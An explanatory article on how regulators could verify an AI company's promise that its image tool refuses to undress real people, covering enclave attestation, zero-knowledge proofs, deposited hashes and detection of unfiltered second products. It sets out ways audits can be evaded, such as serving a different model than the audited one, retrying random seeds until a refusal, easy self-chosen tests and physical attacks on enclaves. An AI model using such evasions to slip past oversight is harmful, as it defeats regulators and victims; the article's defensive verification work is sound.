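Suppose a company promises that its image tool refuses to undress real people. The regulator writes 3,000 requests for a test in an enclave and attaches photographs of consenting volunteers. The company encrypts its image model, filters and their settings for the enclave. The test code sends the requests to the model, and a separate program judges each picture inside the enclave because only the overall result may leave it. The hardware then signs a statement that this model with these filters produced no prohibited images in 3,000 attempts.

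The company's hashes must cover everything that affects a refusal. Schnabl and colleagues deal mainly with a model's weights, but one model can run behind stricter or looser filters, as OpenAI's image models do. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes an attestation that combines a time stamp with hashes of the model, the filtering rules and the software that runs them. If the company changed the filter, the attestation would change even if the model stayed the same.

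The program that judges the pictures can also be wrong. If it overlooks one prohibited picture in five, the upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 clean tests rises from about 0.1% to about 0.125%. The regulator can measure the program's error rate beforehand by running it on pictures that people have judged.

In a zero-knowledge test, the company commits to its model and filter before it receives the requests. It has to see the requests to process them, so it could otherwise prepare the model for them. For the same reason, the regulator would need new requests for the next audit. The company must also not control the random numbers that an image generator uses, or it could repeat each request with different numbers until it got a refusal. Sable deals with this by deriving the random numbers partly from a number that the client supplies.

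Solberg's and Anthropic's results concern language models, and proving every step of a large image generator's computation would need further work. Proving only the filter's decisions would take less computation. If the filter were about as large as the biggest image model that Scaramuzza and colleagues tried, 3,000 proofs would take about six and a half hours on a similar computer. But these proofs would show only that the filter classified the requests as prohibited. The regulator would still have to establish that the product acts on the filter's decisions.

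With either method, the company could no longer invent a score, but the promise could still fail in other ways:

| What could go wrong | Signed or proved test | Same test plus attestation of the live service |
|---|---|---|
| The company reports a false score | Prevented | Prevented |
| Users get another model, or one without the filter | Not detected | Detected on the service that users check |
| The test omits the wording that abusers use | Not detected | Not detected |
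| The company offers another app without the filter | Not detected | Not detected |

### Who writes the test

If the company writes the test, it can choose requests that its filter already blocks. The enclave would run the easy test correctly, and the signature on the perfect score would be genuine. An official who doesn't know how easy the test was may trust the score more than an unsigned report.

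The regulator should therefore write the test or commission it from someone with no stake in the result. A test of whether a model will undress people in photographs would need indirectly worded requests, several languages, repeated attempts, and photographs of men as well as women. Organisations such as Offlimits, the Dutch foundation that caught Grok producing such images, know better than most engineers what abusers ask for. Regulators in several countries could share the cost of one secret test, which they would have to update regularly because abusers find new ways around filters.

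Baker, Kulp and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Even if inspectors can reliably confirm that a model scored below a limit on a risk test, someone must separately work out whether the limit addresses the danger.

### Matching the tested model to the live service

Scaramuzza and colleagues call the difference between the audited model and the one users get the "deployment integrity gap". A dishonest company could keep producing valid proofs about an approved model while serving another. The researchers cite the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that behaved differently during emissions tests.

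Attestation of the live service can close this gap. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave that serves users downloads the signed audit results, then loads the company's model only if its hash matches the audited model's. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the request, the answer and the test score.

A signed answer would help victims and campaigners prove a failure. It would settle most of the questions xAI's lawyers asked Offlimits about its tests, and it would make it hard for a company to deny that its audited system had made the picture.

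A regulator could also check the service directly by opening an ordinary account without telling the company, requesting an attestation, and comparing its hashes with those in the audit. If the company knew which account was the regulator's, it could send that account to an approved server and everyone else to a different one. Users' apps could make the same comparison automatically and warn them if the hashes differed.

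Parts of such a system already exist:

- *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working service that compares the downloaded weights and settings with fixed hashes before it loads the model.
- Microsoft's cloud service Azure runs a language model in protected hardware and publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).
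- *Attestable Audit* (2026), which has a confusingly similar name to the Cambridge prototype, proposes a certificate that links the hash reported by a live server to the model's score on a test.

Ansari found in September 2026 that Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI did not yet provide attested answers through their APIs, although the necessary hardware was on the market. Ansari estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator made attestation compulsory. OpenAI said in November that it was testing "private inference", which uses enclaves to keep users' prompts secret (Miller, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, 2026). The enclaves' attestations could also help a regulator identify the model, if OpenAI includes the model's hash in them and lets outsiders check it.

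Miller also explains how an auditor can find out what software ran on a given day. The provider publishes its source code, the hashes of the finished software, and a log of its attestations, and the auditor compares them. Such a log would be very useful under an order with daily penalties, like the Amsterdam judgment. It would show whether xAI had switched off the approved filter, though it would not prove that Grok had undressed someone on a particular day.

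Without enclaves, a company could attach a zero-knowledge proof to every answer, but at current prices this would be far too expensive for a popular service. *IMMACULATE* (2026) suggests proving only a random sample of live requests. The company commits to its model, records a small amount of data about each answer, and later has to prove that the answers an auditor picks came from that model. If the company had used another model for 5% of requests and each substitution failed the check, checking 59 random requests would give the auditor a 95% chance of catching at least one.

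*AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report by the research group FAR.AI, describes proof of which model version is running as both technically feasible and commercially useful. Such proof would help companies notice if an employee or attacker had tampered with a model. A regulator may therefore find it easier to get companies to adopt this than a tool that only benefits inspectors.

### Trust in chip makers

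With an enclave, the regulator has to trust the hardware maker as well as the auditor. In the prototype, Amazon supplied the protected hardware and ran the data centre. That is acceptable for an audit of a company unconnected to Amazon, but a regulator could rely on it less for an audit of Amazon's own models.

Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in enclaves. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects of a calculation, such as its timing, while others interfere with the processor or its memory. Manufacturers can often fix a fault with an update. Because an attestation includes the version of the protected software, a regulator can then reject results from versions known to be faulty. But a signature made before anyone discovered the fault may be worthless as evidence.

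Physical access is a bigger problem when the audited company owns the machines. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection it promises for its H100 chip, as the IT company noze reports in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. A company with its own data centres has the engineers, time and privacy to attempt such an attack. The regulator could reduce this risk by running the test in somebody else's data centre, but the live service would usually stay on the company's machines.

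Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. Someone who distrusts one maker could then rely on another's signature. But the company's weights and the auditor's questions would be on more machines, and a fault in any one machine could expose both.

Zero-knowledge proofs require trust in the mathematics and the software rather than in chip makers. Some also start from secret numbers that must be destroyed, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. A large enough quantum computer could break several current methods, including those that Scaramuzza and colleagues used. They accept this risk for an audit that has to remain valid for five to ten years. A court that might need the evidence for longer should choose a method that resists quantum computers, even though its proofs are larger.

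### Looking for a second product

A company could correctly attest that its main app uses the filter while offering another product without it, much as X restricted the public Grok account but not the standalone app. If the other product is public, an official can find it by searching websites and app stores. Private access for business customers and copies of the model used inside the company are harder to find.

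Baker and colleagues examine this problem for international agreements on AI, where a government might hide violations from its rivals. They distinguish checking a party's declared computing from finding its undeclared computing. Attested tests and zero-knowledge proofs help only with declared computing. To find undeclared computing, inspectors would have to account for how known data centres use their chips and look for secret data centres.

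They propose six sources of evidence:

- security features in AI chips that record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, electricity use, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

A government could start with whistleblowers and interviews, which need little new technology. Most technical methods still need years of development. For the chip-based method, for instance, engineers would have to design security features that rival countries could inspect, and find a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. Countries might also have to replace insecure chips already in use. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers solve these problems, a determined government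 could get around the technical methods.

The proposals cover work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. They would suit a ban on training very powerful models, but a small company can run an undressing app on far fewer chips. A national regulator would find it more practical to require a signed list of every product that uses a model, and to punish the company if a whistleblower or customer reveals one it left out. Large-scale monitoring could also expose trade secrets and concentrate power in whoever controls it.

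### Use by regulators and courts

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that any regulator or court had relied on an attested AI test or a zero-knowledge proof to decide whether a company had kept its promise. The developers of both prototypes tested them on public models and data, without involving a regulator or a company under investigation. Anthropic suggests that provable answers could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, but no such limits are yet in force.

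Courts already use the simplest of these tools, the hash, as the Delhi High Court did for the recordings in the Sadhguru case. A judge could order a company to deposit hashes of its model and filter on the day it promises a fix. This would require no enclave and cost almost nothing. If someone later disputed the promise, an expert could check whether the model and filter the company handed over for testing matched the deposited hashes.

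The evidence a company can show an auditor today is mostly logs, according to noze. Amazon's AI service Bedrock doesn't even log requests and answers until a customer turns logging on. A regulator who wants to know what a system did in January must have the company start keeping records before then, because no later proof can recover a model, a filter setting or an answer that nobody saved.
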